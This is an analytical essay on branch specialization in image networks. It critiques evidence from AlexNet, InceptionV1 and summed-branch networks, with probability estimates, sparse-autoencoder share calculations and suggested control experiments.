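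If the weights weren't centered, color could come first even without groups, just because gray and color kernels differed in total connection strength. Suppose each gray kernel connects to all four second-layer kernels with strength 1, and each color kernel connects to all four with strength 2. There are no groups, because A, B, C and D all take input in the same proportions. Yet the first left singular vector is proportional to (1, 1, 2, 2), which separates gray from color perfectly.

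Ordinary PCA doesn't remove this difference either. If the first-layer kernels are the rows, PCA subtracts the mean of each column, which is 1.5. The gray rows become −0.5 throughout and the color rows 0.5, so they still differ by 1. Removing the difference requires also subtracting the mean of each row. In the two-group example, this extra step changes nothing because every row and column has the same mean.

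A difference in total strength is quite possible. Color differences in photographs are small, and a network could compensate with larger outgoing weights for its color kernels or larger weights within the kernels themselves. In a plain ReLU network, doubling a kernel and its bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, so the size of the outgoing weights alone is weak evidence of what the network does.

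The second layer can distinguish the two cases, because A and B get different scores from C and D if the groups are real, while all four get the same score if the totals are unequal. Voss and colleagues also plotted the second-layer kernels, with the same tentative labels on the axes, but when they say that Gabor filters and color features lie far apart, they are describing the first layer.

Even a correctly centered analysis wouldn't show how strong the division is. If the strengths in the example were 2.6 within groups and 2.4 between them, the separating vector would be the same and would still come first after centering. Only its singular value would change, from 6 to 0.4. The article proposes two groups with "relatively small weights between them", but it reports no singular values, so the weights between the groups could be almost as large as those within them.

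Even a table of random numbers has a first singular vector, so a useful test is whether the real table's first singular value is larger than a shuffled table's. Shuffling the weights within each row would keep each first-layer kernel's total strength but destroy any tendency to connect strongly to particular second-layer kernels. Voss and colleagues report no such comparison.

I doubt that chance alone produced the color axis, though.

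In a layer of 64 kernels, scores on a random vector would typically correlate with the kernels' colorfulness at only about 0.13, far too little for a visible separation. The evidence for the frequency axis is weaker, because color kernels tend to be coarse, so a vector that sorts kernels by one property partly sorts them by the other, and because people chose both labels after looking at the plots.

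Automatic methods could reduce the dependence on such labels. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) presents a method for finding the image properties that account for most of the variation in the activity of a group of channels. According to its abstract, the method correctly identified them for an artificial set of Gabor filters and for the first two layers of InceptionV1. Because the method uses activity, it could provide an independent description of each kernel to compare with the scores from the weights.

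The most direct test would be to delete the weights between the two groups. If the groups in an ordinary network are only loosely connected, this should hurt its accuracy much less than deleting the same number of weights between two random halves. Voss and colleagues didn't try this. Their evidence also comes from a single architecture, and both copies learned to classify ordinary photographs. The agreement between the copies shows that the result doesn't depend on ImageNet's particular images and labels. But a network without branches in any layer would be a better test, because corrections from InceptionV1's later branches pass back through the first two layers during training.

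### A prediction for four branches

If color is the largest factor in the connections and frequency the second, as the decomposition suggests, a network with more than two branches should divide its kernels by frequency as well as by color. Voss and colleagues built their four-branch network to test this prediction. They trained it on ImageNet and, apart from the branches, modeled it roughly on InceptionV1. The table gives their description of each branch.

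| Branch | Spatial frequency | Color |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | black and white |
| 2 | middle | mostly black and white |
| 3 | middle | color |
| 4 | low | color |

Branches 2 and 3 have similar frequencies but differ in color, while branches 3 and 4 are both colored but differ in frequency. If these descriptions are accurate, neither property is merely a by-product of the other. There is no branch for fine color patterns, which is expected because fine color variation makes up so little of a natural image.

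The prediction could have failed, because Gabor filters also differ in orientation and the branches might have divided into horizontal and vertical stripes instead. Tamura's three-branch version of AlexNet is also consistent with the prediction.

Still, someone could have made the same guess without decomposing any weights, because first-layer kernels differ most obviously in color and fineness. Voss and colleagues say only that the prediction "seems like it may be true". They give no kernel counts for this small network, and they don't report decomposing the weights of an unbranched version of it, which would have shown whether the groups in that version's connections match the four branches.

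## InceptionV1: color and curve detectors in the smallest branches

Unlike AlexNet's halves, InceptionV1's branches differ in kernel size and number of channels, and either difference could make a given kind of feature more likely to form in one branch. The branches are also deeper in the network, where people can't label the channels just by looking at the kernels.

### The Inception block

InceptionV1 starts with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine Inception blocks. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) gave each block four branches. Each branch receives every channel of the previous block, and the next block receives all four branches' outputs, concatenated.

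The first branch is a single layer of 1×1 kernels, which combine the channels at each position without using neighboring positions. The second has a 1×1 layer followed by a 3×3 layer, and the third a 1×1 layer followed by a 5×5 layer. The fourth replaces each value with the largest one in its 3×3 neighborhood (max pooling) and then applies a 1×1 layer. The table gives the channel counts for the first three blocks. Where a branch has two convolutional layers, the number before the arrow is for the 1×1 layer.

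| Branch | mixed3a (reads 192 channels) | mixed3b (reads 256) | mixed4a (reads 480) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 64 | 128 | 192 |
| 3×3 | 96 → 128 | 128 → 192 | 96 → 208 |
| 5×5 | 16 → 32 | 32 → 96 | 16 → 48 |
| Pooling | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Total output | 256 | 480 | 512 |

The 5×5 branch has the fewest channels in mixed4a, but the pooling branch has fewer in mixed3b, and the two have the same number in the other seven blocks. Voss and colleagues are therefore only roughly right to call the 5×5 branch the smallest.

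The 1×1 layer in front of the 5×5 kernels is there to save computation. In mixed3a, 32 kernels of 5×5 that read all 192 channels directly would need 153,600 weights. Reducing the input to 16 channels first brings this down to 15,872, but all 32 kernels then have to work from the same 16 channels. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* treats the two layers as a single 5×5 layer, ignoring the ReLU between them. The weight that connects incoming channel k to kernel j at position p is then

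weight_jk(p) ≈ Σ_b V_jb(p) U_bk, with b running from 1 to 16

where U holds the 1×1 weights and V the 5×5 weights. Each of the 16 rows of U is one fixed mixture of the incoming channels, and every kernel in the branch has to build its feature from those mixtures. The 3×3 branch is much less cramped, with 96 mixtures for 128 kernels.

In AlexNet, each half's first-layer channels feed only that half's second layer, whereas all the channels of an Inception block feed the next block together. If the separation between branches draws related features into the 5×5 branch, it must do so through the narrow 1×1 layer before the 5×5 kernels. The 1×1 and pooling branches have no layer of weights that reads only its own branch, so by the standard of Xie and colleagues they are groups of kernels in an ordinary layer rather than separate branches.

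### What the 5×5 branches contain

*Branch Specialization*, by Voss and colleagues, reports that mixed3a has nine channels that distinguish black and white from color, all in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 channels. In mixed3b, Voss and colleagues counted 30 curve-related features, including curves, double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. All 30 are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of that layer's 480 channels. This branch also has more than its share of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which share components with the curve detectors.

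These numbers describe where each kind of feature is located. The nine black-and-white detectors make up 28 percent of their branch and the 30 curve-related features make up 31 percent of theirs, so most of each branch consists of other features.

For mixed4a, the article says that the 5×5 branch appears to specialize in complex shapes and 3D geometry, but it gives no count because nobody had labeled the whole layer. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, had the same impression of this branch. They think channel 406 in mixed4a detects tilted circles in 3D, because the photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The channel also looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with some confusing secondary responses, and they acknowledge that labels in this layer are a judgment call. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in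 InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports further examples in the 5×5 branches from mixed4a to mixed4e and in one 1×1 branch.

The way these features are built gives some reason to expect them to be grouped together. In *A guided tour*, almost all the large weights of a typical black-and-white detector are negative. It responds unless one of many color features is active, so it roughly computes "not (color 1 or color 2 or …)". Nine such detectors need much the same color features, so a few of the 16 shared mixtures could supply all nine. Mixed3b's curve-related features combine simpler curve detectors from mixed3a in different arrangements, so a circle detector and a spiral detector can use the same pieces. The narrow layers' weights would show whether they carry mostly color in one block and curves in the other, but Voss and colleagues don't analyze those weights.

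They think the pattern is much clearer here than in AlexNet's later layers because, in their experience, specialization stands out when a branch is only a small part of its layer and can concentrate on a small subset of the features. The odds of getting these two counts by random placement are easy to calculate.

### The odds of random placement

If the features were placed at random, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a would get 9 × 32/256, or about 1.1, of the black-and-white detectors. The branch in mixed3b would get 30 × 96/480 = 6 of the curve-related features. The formula for k features landing in one branch gives the probability that all of them end up there:

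mixed3a: 32/256 × 31/255 × … × 24/248 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

mixed3b: 96/480 × 95/479 × … × 67/451 ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³

That is about 2.5 in 10⁹ for the first and 2 in 10²³ for the second, consistent with the looser bounds of 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10²⁰ in *Branch Specialization*.

These probabilities would remain very small even if the analysis had substantial errors. If Voss and colleagues had looked through a thousand combinations of feature type and branch and reported the most striking one, the chance of finding at least one result like mixed3a's would still be no more than 2.5 in a million. If they had overlooked ten curve-related features in mixed3b's other branches, so that the true figure was 30 out of 40, the probability of a result that uneven would be below one in a trillion.

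But the calculation treats every feature as a separate draw. If nine black-and-white detectors depend on the same color mixtures, they may form together or not at all, and a single event early in training could place all nine. If each branch's chance of receiving such a group were proportional to its number of channels, the group would land in the 5×5 branch one time in eight in mixed3a and one time in five in mixed3b. This would happen in both layers one time in 40, which is unremarkable for two examples that people chose because they were striking. The counts are therefore strong evidence that related features gather, but they give little evidence that something about the 5×5 branch causes them to gather there.

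The published counts come from one trained network. Training it repeatedly would show whether the same features end up in the same branch each time. Voss and colleagues write that branches specialized in curves seem to be quite common, but they call this anecdotal, and they carefully characterized only the one in mixed3b.

### Labels made by hand

The counts appear to be based on the catalog in *A guided tour*, which sorts the 1,056 channels of InceptionV1's first five layers into families. The catalog calls them "ad-hoc, human defined collections". Some channels received an article's worth of analysis and many others only a few minutes.

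The labels aren't independent of the branches. The researchers based them partly on how each channel is built from the previous layer, as well as on optimized images and photographs. Channels in the 5×5 branch are all built from the same few mixtures of the previous layer's channels, so this method tends to put them in the same family. Chris Olah, who started the catalog, was also the first to notice branch specialization, because a tool made it easy to browse a layer's channels. The "curve-related" group is broad and includes several kinds of shape, and someone who knew the branches could have drawn its boundary to match them.

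The 5×5 branch of mixed3a contains about 28 million different sets of nine channels, and a category defined to match any one of them would give the same probability of 2.5 in a billion. A correction can account for a search through categories that were fixed in advance, but not for categories that were adjusted to fit the branch.

I don't think this explains away the curve result, because the simplest curve detectors in mixed3b have passed much stricter tests. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves of the wrong orientation, without seeing how strongly one of these detectors, channel 379, responded to them. The labels matched the responses well. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the channel's total activity, and some of the remainder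 came from subtle curves missed in the hand labeling. They also tested the whole family of ten with rotated photographs and artificial curves, and found that each detector prefers its own orientation. Even without the other 20 features, the probability that all ten would land in the 5×5 branch by chance is about 7 in 100 million.

These tests show that the ten channels respond to curves, but they don't rule out curve features in the other branches. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found additional curve features that aren't visible in single channels. The black-and-white detectors have had no comparable testing. Distill asks readers to treat this series of articles as "early stage exploratory research".

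A blind relabeling would take little work. Someone who didn't know which branch each channel belonged to could categorize the channels in shuffled order, using only photographs and optimized images, and then count each category by branch.

### The kernel-size objection

Voss and colleagues themselves raise another problem, which better labels wouldn't solve. The 5×5 branch is small, but it also has the largest kernels in its layer. A feature that needs a wide view of the image has to form there, and would do so even if the branches could exchange information freely.

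In mixed3a, a 1×1 kernel covers a window 27 pixels across, a 3×3 kernel 43 pixels and a 5×5 kernel 59. In mixed3b, the windows are up to 59, 75 and 91 pixels across. A large circle or spiral may fit only in the 91-pixel window. Szegedy and colleagues designed the block to cover clusters of units with correlated activity. They expected many clusters to be concentrated in one small region and fewer to be spread over larger areas, which would need larger kernels. By their reasoning, the 5×5 branch should collect widely spread patterns.

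*Branch Specialization* replies by comparing mixed3a and mixed3b, which are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If kernel size alone determined how branches specialize, one would expect the two blocks' 5×5 branches to contain the same kinds of features. But Voss and colleagues see no curve detectors in mixed3a's 5×5 branch and no color detectors in mixed3b's.

This point has some merit, because mixed3a and mixed3b both contain the features that their 5×5 branches lack. According to *Curve Detectors*, mixed3a has curve detectors much like those in mixed3b, so mixed3a's must have formed in branches with smaller kernels. *A guided tour* lists color detectors in mixed3b, and these must also be outside the 5×5 branch. So curve detectors can form without 5×5 kernels, and a 5×5 branch doesn't always specialize in color.

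This reply fails against a slightly more careful version of the objection, in which the features that benefit most from a wide window differ between blocks. Mixed3a's curve detectors are simpler than mixed3b's circles and spirals, and a 43-pixel window may be enough for them. A black-and-white detector has to respond to the absence of color across a whole area, so it could plausibly benefit from the widest window in mixed3a. *A guided tour* describes mixed3b as straddling two levels of abstraction, with boundary detectors first appearing there, so the two layers are less alike than the reply requires. The 5×5 branch is also smaller in mixed3a. A family of 30 curve-related features would nearly fill it there but takes up less than a third of the branch in mixed3b.

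AlexNet is better evidence against the objection than anything in InceptionV1. Its two halves have the same kernel sizes, yet color features still gather in one half in most runs, so related features don't need larger kernels to gather. Kernel size could still determine where they gather when the branches differ.

Branch size also has a problem as an explanation. Mixed3a's pooling branch has 32 output channels too, and Voss and colleagues report no specialization there. The branch may have a specialization that they didn't describe, but if it has none, having few output channels isn't enough to cause specialization. The narrow 16-channel layer, which the pooling branch lacks, would then be a more likely cause.

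### A control that nobody seems to have used

Training InceptionV1 with the same kernel size in every branch but unchanged channel counts would separate these explanations. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with feature counts for each branch.

Something close to it has existed for years, apparently by accident. TensorFlow (2016), a machine-learning library from Google, includes a version of InceptionV1 known as TF-Slim, whose channel counts match the original in every block. But the branch that should have 5×5 kernels has 3×3 kernels. The same substitution occurs in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet*, where a comment calls it "a known bug". PyTorch also offers trained weights for this version, and its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is 69.8 percent. (The documentation says that the weights come from the original paper, which can't be literally true, since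 weights for a 5×5 kernel don't fit a 3×3 one.)

In these versions, the second and third branches of mixed3a both consist of a 1×1 layer and a 3×3 layer. They differ only in size, with 96 channels leading to 128 in one and 16 leading to 32 in the other. The black-and-white detectors could therefore serve as a test:

- If they still gather in the 32-channel branch, the larger kernels weren't needed to bring them there, and the branch's small size or its narrow 1×1 layer becomes the likeliest cause.
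- If they gather in the 128-channel branch, or in different branches in different runs, kernel size probably decided the location in the original network.
- If they scatter across the layer, the larger kernels may have caused the grouping itself.

The second outcome would be harder to recognize because the larger branch makes up half the layer. Nine detectors would all be in it by chance in about one of every 590 networks.

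Voss and colleagues decomposed the first two layers of the TF-Slim version to find the color axis, but they report no counts for its branches. Getting those counts would require little more than labeling, though they wouldn't be a perfect comparison with the original. PyTorch's version, for example, uses batch normalization, which rescales each channel's activity during training and was introduced after the original InceptionV1. A fair test would train versions with each kernel size under the same procedure, from several random starts. The branches would still differ in size, a difference that only branches of identical design, like ResNeXt's, remove.

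## InceptionV1 re-examined with sparse autoencoders

The counts of color and curve detectors in InceptionV1's 5×5 branches rely on a single label for each channel, but some channels don't fit one label. Researchers cataloging the network's early channels couldn't classify channel 44 of conv2d1, a layer without branches. Gorton later separated its activity into several features, including brightness gradients at various orientations, color contrast and complex Gabor filters. Including this channel in a count of color channels would be partly wrong, and so would leaving it out.

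The usual explanation for such channels is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has channels if each feature is a combination of channels and each channel takes part in several features. According to *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), researchers now widely believe many features take this form and have largely stopped analyzing channels one at a time.

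Superposition can make a feature look more localized than it is. Suppose a curve feature has a weight of 0.6 on one channel in the 5×5 branch and 0.2 on each of 16 channels in other branches. The first channel looks like a curve detector, while the other 16 look like detectors of whatever activates them more strongly. Someone counting channels would therefore assign the curve feature entirely to the 5×5 branch and miss the 16 channels in other branches.

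A single channel can also contain two features. The 30 curve-related channels in mixed3b include double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two orientations. Gorton found that one of these detectors, channel 359, consists mainly of two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. The double-curve feature may be an artifact, because it weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger when Gorton made the sparse autoencoder favor fewer active features.

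### Dividing a feature among branches

The method behind these results is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features. Its input x is the activity of all the layer's channels at one position in the image, and it approximates x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each direction d has one weight for every channel, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. There are usually several times as many directions as channels, but training keeps most of the f's at zero for any given input. Like independent component analysis, the method uses no labels.

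If the autoencoder covers a whole layer, each direction has weights in all four branches, and we can calculate each branch's share. The share depends on how we add up the weights. In the curve example, the direction has one weight of 0.6 in the 5×5 branch and 16 weights of 0.2 in the other branches, so its length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The 5×5 branch has 60 percent of the length, 36 percent of the squared length, and 16 percent of the sum of the unsquared weights (0.6 out of 3.8).

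Only the last two measures divide the feature into parts that add up to 100 percent. The length in the other branches is 0.8, so the length shares add up to 140 percent. A branch can therefore have more than half of a feature's length while most of the feature's squared length is in the other branches.

The chance level differs too. In a random direction, every channel has the same expected squared weight, so a branch with n of a layer's N channels gets n/N of the squared length on average. Its share of the length is typically about √(n/N), which is much larger for a small branch. The channel counts from Szegedy and colleagues give these values:

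| Branch | Channels | Chance share of squared length | Chance share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b, 5×5 | 96 of 480 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| mixed4a, 5×5 | 48 of 512 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| mixed4b and mixed4c, 5×5 | 64 of 512 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| mixed4d, 5×5 | 64 of 528 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| mixed4d, 1×1 | 112 of 528 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| mixed4e, 5×5 | 128 of 832 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| mixed5b, 5×5 | 128 of 1,024 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

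Random directions typically differ from these values by only 0.02 or 0.03, because they spread their weight over hundreds of channels. An autoencoder's directions often depend on far fewer channels, so their shares would vary more even if the branches made no difference.

### Curve features in mixed3b

Gorton at first assumed that each feature stays within one branch. To save computation, she trained one autoencoder on only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and another on only the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. She reasoned that space in these layers is limited, so a feature would probably form in the branch whose kernel size suited it best. These autoencoders couldn't test the assumption, because each one's directions had no weights outside its branch.

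Bozoukov reports that Gorton noticed significant superposition across branches, which counts against the assumption and makes it better to train one autoencoder on the whole layer. Gorton did so for mixed3b in *Group Crosscoders*, but didn't report how each feature was distributed across the branches.

Some of the additional curve features that Gorton found respond to orientations that no single channel covers. They come from the autoencoder for the 5×5 branch, so they show that counting channels misses curve features in that branch, but they don't show how much of any feature lies outside it.

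The probability of about 2 in 10²³ for the 30 curve-related channels therefore concerns only where people found those channels. It doesn't show that the branch contains everything the layer represents about curves.

The curve features' share in the 5×5 branch would be more informative if compared with the shares of other features in the same layer. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activity of every channel, so channels whose activity varies more tend to get larger weights. If the 5×5 channels varied more than the others, every kind of feature would have an inflated share there, so a large share for curve features wouldn't by itself show specialization.

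A kernel in mixed4a can detect a direction that crosses mixed3b's branches as easily as one within a single branch. But each branch in mixed3b has to compute its part of a feature without the others, so a curve feature can cross branches only if some of the other branches also compute something about curves. This is plausible, because they can all use mixed3a's curve detectors.

Gorton studied the same trained network that the original counts came from. She compared a PyTorch copy with the original and corrected small differences in a normalization step that had considerably changed the network's behavior. Her features can therefore be compared directly with the original channels, but studying one trained network can't establish whether curve features would gather in the same branch after retraining.

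In a separate preliminary study of mixed5b, the last Inception block, Gorton found interpretable features in channels that respond to unrelated things, according to Bozoukov. Gorton also found a chain of connected features leading from mixed5a to mixed5b. The chance level for the 5×5 branch is lower in mixed5b than in mixed3b, so the same share in mixed5b would be stronger evidence of specialization.

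### Animals and colors in mixed4a to mixed4e

Bozoukov extended the search to the five blocks from mixed4a to mixed4e, training one autoencoder on each whole block. These autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features at each position. Each has 16 times as many directions as its block has channels, or 8,448 in mixed4d. The encoder, which calculates the f's, uses the same weights as the directions. Bozoukov chose this design because ordinary sparse autoencoders often have many features that never activate.

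Each autoencoder learned from about a billion samples of activity. Bozoukov took the ten positions with the strongest activity from each ImageNet photograph, since most other positions show background. The results therefore describe the network's response to the most prominent parts of a photograph.

In mixed4a, the 5×5 branch has features for complex geometric shapes, as *Branch Specialization* had suggested. In the next four blocks, Bozoukov found mostly animal features in it:

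- mixed4b has features for animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left or standing on the right side of the picture.
- mixed4c has a mixture of these and more general animal features.
- mixed4d and mixed4e have features that seem to be specific to species.

Color features in mixed4d had a large share in the 1×1 branch instead. Bozoukov presents all of these as examples rather than a full inventory, in a five-page paper published at a workshop of the 2025 CVPR computer vision conference.

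For animal-part features in mixed4d, the share in the 5×5 branch was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Bozoukov concludes that these neurons represent a majority of animal features, but gives neither a formula for the share nor a chance level. The two possible definitions lead to quite different conclusions:

| | If 0.4 to 0.6 is a share of length | If it is a share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.35 | 0.12 |
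| Squared length in the 5×5 branch | 16 to 36 percent | 40 to 60 percent |
| Squared length compared with chance | 1.3 to 3 times | 3.3 to 5 times |

If the shares are fractions of length, every such feature lies mostly outside the 5×5 branch, and those at the lower end are barely more concentrated in it than a random direction. If they are fractions of squared length, the features are substantially concentrated in the branch, although only those above 0.5 have most of their weight there.

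One example suggests that the second reading may be right. Bozoukov writes that about 40 percent of the "total norm" of an animal feature in mixed4c lies in the 5×5 branch, and elsewhere that neurons in this branch contribute most to the feature. A 40 percent share of the length would be only 16 percent of the squared length. The other three branches would share the remaining 84 percent, so at least one would have 28 percent or more and contribute more than the 5×5 branch. But Bozoukov may have meant that the branch has the largest individual weights, not the largest total, or may have added up the weights without squaring them.

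The choice between length and squared length matters for this feature too. About one in 20 random directions in mixed4c would reach 40 percent as a share of length, but 40 percent of squared length would be far more than any random direction produces.

Even on the more favorable reading, single examples are weak evidence when there are thousands of features to choose from. If every feature in mixed4d consisted of ten equally weighted channels placed at random, about 2 percent of the features, or roughly 200, would have at least four of those channels in the 5×5 branch, giving them a share of 0.4 or more. A whole category of features with such shares is much better evidence, provided nobody selected its members for being in the branch.

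About 40 percent of ImageNet's classes are animate things, so animal features are probably common in every branch of these blocks. A branch specializes in animals only if animal features have larger shares in it than the block's other features do. Bozoukov plots shares for the 1×1 and 5×5 branches of mixed4d but not for its 3×3 branch, which has 288 of the 528 channels. Averaging the shares for each category in all four branches would show whether animal features are more concentrated in the 5×5 branch than other features are. Adding up one feature's four shares would show which definition of share Bozoukov used.

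If color features do gather in the 1×1 branch, kernel size is a more likely reason than private connections. The branch has no private connections that could draw related features together, and its kernels can detect a color without using neighboring positions. This would fit Gorton's original idea that features form where the kernel size suits them, even though they don't stay entirely in one branch.

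### Do branches with the same kernel size specialize alike?

Bozoukov also claims that branches with the same kernel size specialize in similar features across layers. The first evidence is a chain of connected features. Two features in mixed4b, for animals facing left and right, feed the mixed4c feature described above, which feeds features for dogs' legs and fluffy white fur in mixed4d. According to Bozoukov, the 5×5 branch of each feature's block contributes the most to that feature.

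To find such links, Bozoukov removes the activity most closely related to a feature, finds the activity that changes most in the next block, and matches it to a feature there. This can show that one feature affects another, but each branch reads the whole previous block, so two 5×5 branches can be linked without having any special relation. Showing a preference would require counting the links between all pairs of branches and comparing those counts with the numbers expected from the branches' sizes. The feature labels are also imprecise. The paper describes the mixed4c feature as detecting animal faces in one place and animals near the bottom of the picture in another.

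The second piece of evidence comes from UMAP, a method that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions, keeping neighbors together where possible. Bozoukov mapped the directions associated with the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c, and the animal features formed a similar ring around the others in both maps. But two maps can have the same shape even if their points represent different features. The feature descriptions are more direct evidence, and they support similarity mainly between neighboring blocks.

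Across InceptionV1, branches with the same kernel size don't always specialize in the same kind of feature. Black-and-white versus color detectors are concentrated in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a and curve detectors in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, while the color features in mixed4d are concentrated in the 1×1 branch. Kernel size may still influence where features form.

### Features that need more than one direction

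All of these shares depend on the assumption that the autoencoder's directions are the network's own features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that these directions are only candidate features, because an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's activity even when it is built on wrong assumptions about the features, for example that each feature is a single direction.

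This assumption looks doubtful for curves. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from one continuous family of curve representations, so the separate detectors are like samples from a continuum. Its method groups directions into blocks, each of which can represent a whole family. In tests on artificial data made from known shapes such as circles and spheres, the block methods recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance for each shape, compared with about 53 percent for an autoencoder that, like Bozoukov's, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

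A continuous family can make the shares of single directions misleading. In a simplified case, a curve at angle θ has the direction

cos θ · u + sin θ · v

where u and v have length 1 and are at right angles. Suppose u lies entirely in the 5×5 branch and v has half of its squared length there. The branch's share of squared length is then cos²θ + ½ sin²θ, which varies from 100 percent to 50 percent depending on the angle. An autoencoder that happened to pick directions close to u would make curves look almost completely localized, and one that picked directions close to v would make them look much less so.

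The share of the whole plane avoids this problem. It is the average of the shares of u and v, 75 percent, and is the same for any pair of perpendicular directions that spans the plane. Its chance level is still n/N. Nobody seems to have published such shares for InceptionV1's branches, but they would be straightforward to calculate from the blocks Fel and colleagues found.

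## Identical branches whose outputs are added

In InceptionV1, a branch's size or kernel width could decide which features form there. Branches of identical design remove both differences and leave only the random starting weights. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, a preprint marked as under review, studied networks that add the outputs of M copies of one smaller network:

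f(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_M(x)

Each branch starts from its own random weights, and training adjusts all the branches together to make their sum correct. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so only chance determines which branch learns which feature.

### Sixteen branches on CIFAR-10

For image classification, Brokman and Gilboa shrank ResNet18, a standard network, from about 11.2 million parameters to about 80,000 and used 16 copies of the smaller network as branches. Each branch produces one score for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The network adds each class's scores across the branches, and the softmax function turns the ten totals into probabilities.

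After training, some branches gave high scores mainly to particular classes, while others produced almost nothing for any image. Brokman and Gilboa call the latter silent branches and count a branch as active if its response is at least 10 percent as large as the strongest branch's.

Branches also differed in which images they scored highest within a class. For horses, deer and birds, the two most informative branches were 10 and 14. Brokman and Gilboa looked at the 20 test images in each class (2 percent) that each branch scored highest. Branch 10 favored close-ups of heads, while branch 14 favored whole bodies, including horses with riders. The difference was still visible among the top 7 percent of horse images. The training labels don't include viewing distance, so the network formed this division without instruction, much like AlexNet's division by color.

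The evidence for this is thin, though, because Brokman and Gilboa chose the branches and classes after training and judged the images by eye, without counting close-ups. A stronger test could label all 1,000 horse images in the test set as near or far, without seeing the scores, and then compare the labels with the scores.

They also report that the branches' outputs have low covariance, as they would if branches rarely shared a task. But they define covariance as the product of two branches' outputs, summed over the images, without subtracting averages or correcting for size. By this definition, a silent branch has nearly zero covariance with every other branch, so the low values are partly a result of many branches being silent.

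### Nine branches that draw a picture

The same paper describes an image generator with nine branches. It is adapted from StarGAN v2, a network that redraws the subject of a photograph as a member of another class, for example turning a cat into a dog. The generator learns alongside a second network that distinguishes its pictures from real ones. Each branch outputs an image, and the final picture is the sum of all nine plus a heavily smoothed copy of the input.

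A person can therefore look at each branch's contribution directly. With faces, the branches separated shiny highlights, diffuse light, hue and texture. With animals, they separated color patterns, different textures of fur, whiskers and contours, hue, and the eyes and nose. Brokman and Gilboa used some of these partial images to outline cats' eyes, although the training labels were only cat, dog and wild animal.

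In the main version of this generator, however, the branches don't receive the same input. A learned smoothing step first divides the photograph into nine components, roughly by fineness of detail, and passes a different one to each branch. A branch that receives only fine detail is bound to draw whiskers rather than broad areas of color. An appendix shows what random starting weights can do by themselves, using a version without this step in which every branch receives the whole photograph. The partial images are similar but of lower quality, so the separate inputs can't fully explain the specialization.

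### A problem with four data points

To study the process in its simplest form, Brokman and Gilboa reduced each branch to a single unit,

v_k(x) = σ(w_k x + b_k)

where σ is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. In one version of the problem, the units have to add up to 1 at x = −1, to 0.5 at x = 0 and to 1 at x = 1. (The middle point appears twice, which makes the two target values equally common.) They trained networks of 2 to 30 units from 1,000 random starts each and counted a run as successful if the squared errors added up to less than 0.0001. The success rate rose with the number of units and was close to 100 percent from ten units on.

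Much of this rise may occur because additional units make it more likely that training starts with weights of both signs. The target falls and then rises, but a single unit can only rise or only fall, so a solution needs at least one positive and one negative weight. If both signs are equally likely at the start, two units have the same sign in half of starts, while ten units all have the same sign in one start out of 512. Training can reverse a sign, so these odds don't translate directly into success rates.

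In the other version, the targets are 1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2. Here the number of active units stayed nearly constant as Brokman and Gilboa added units, so almost all the extra ones were inactive. In one run with 20 units, three were active. Extra branches thus seem to make a solution easier to find while contributing little to it.

By the standard of Xie and colleagues, these units are an ordinary hidden layer with outgoing weights fixed at 1, not separate branches. The toy problem shows that a network can leave surplus parts inactive, and this apparently doesn't require the parts to be separate.

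### One error for all branches

Brokman and Gilboa explain specialization by splitting the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight and determines how training adjusts it. Suppose the loss on one example is L = ½(f − y)², where y is the target. A weight w in branch k affects only that branch's output, and the output affects the loss only through the total, f. The chain rule then gives

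∂L/∂w = (f − y) × ∂v_k/∂w

The first factor is the error of the whole network, which is the same for every branch. The second measures how strongly the branch's own output depends on the weight, and it contains no terms from the other branches. Brokman and Gilboa call these factors collaborative and distributive. In a classifier, the first factor is a list of differences between predicted and target probabilities, one per class.

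For example, suppose the target is 1 and two branches output 0.6 and 0.1. The total is 0.7, so both branches receive an error of −0.3. If training then raises the first branch's output to 0.9, the total is correct and the error is zero. The second branch also stops changing, although its output is still 0.1. If each branch were trained separately on the same target, their errors would be −0.4 and −0.9, and the second would keep changing until it reached 1 by itself.

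A solved example therefore no longer changes any branch, including those that contributed nothing to solving it, so silent branches can persist. The formula also shows why branches need random starting weights. Two branches with identical weights have the same private factor and the same error, so they receive identical adjustments and stay identical.

The argument also applies to AlexNet. Its third layer adds a subtotal from each GPU before applying the ReLU, so backpropagation sends the same error to both halves at that sum.

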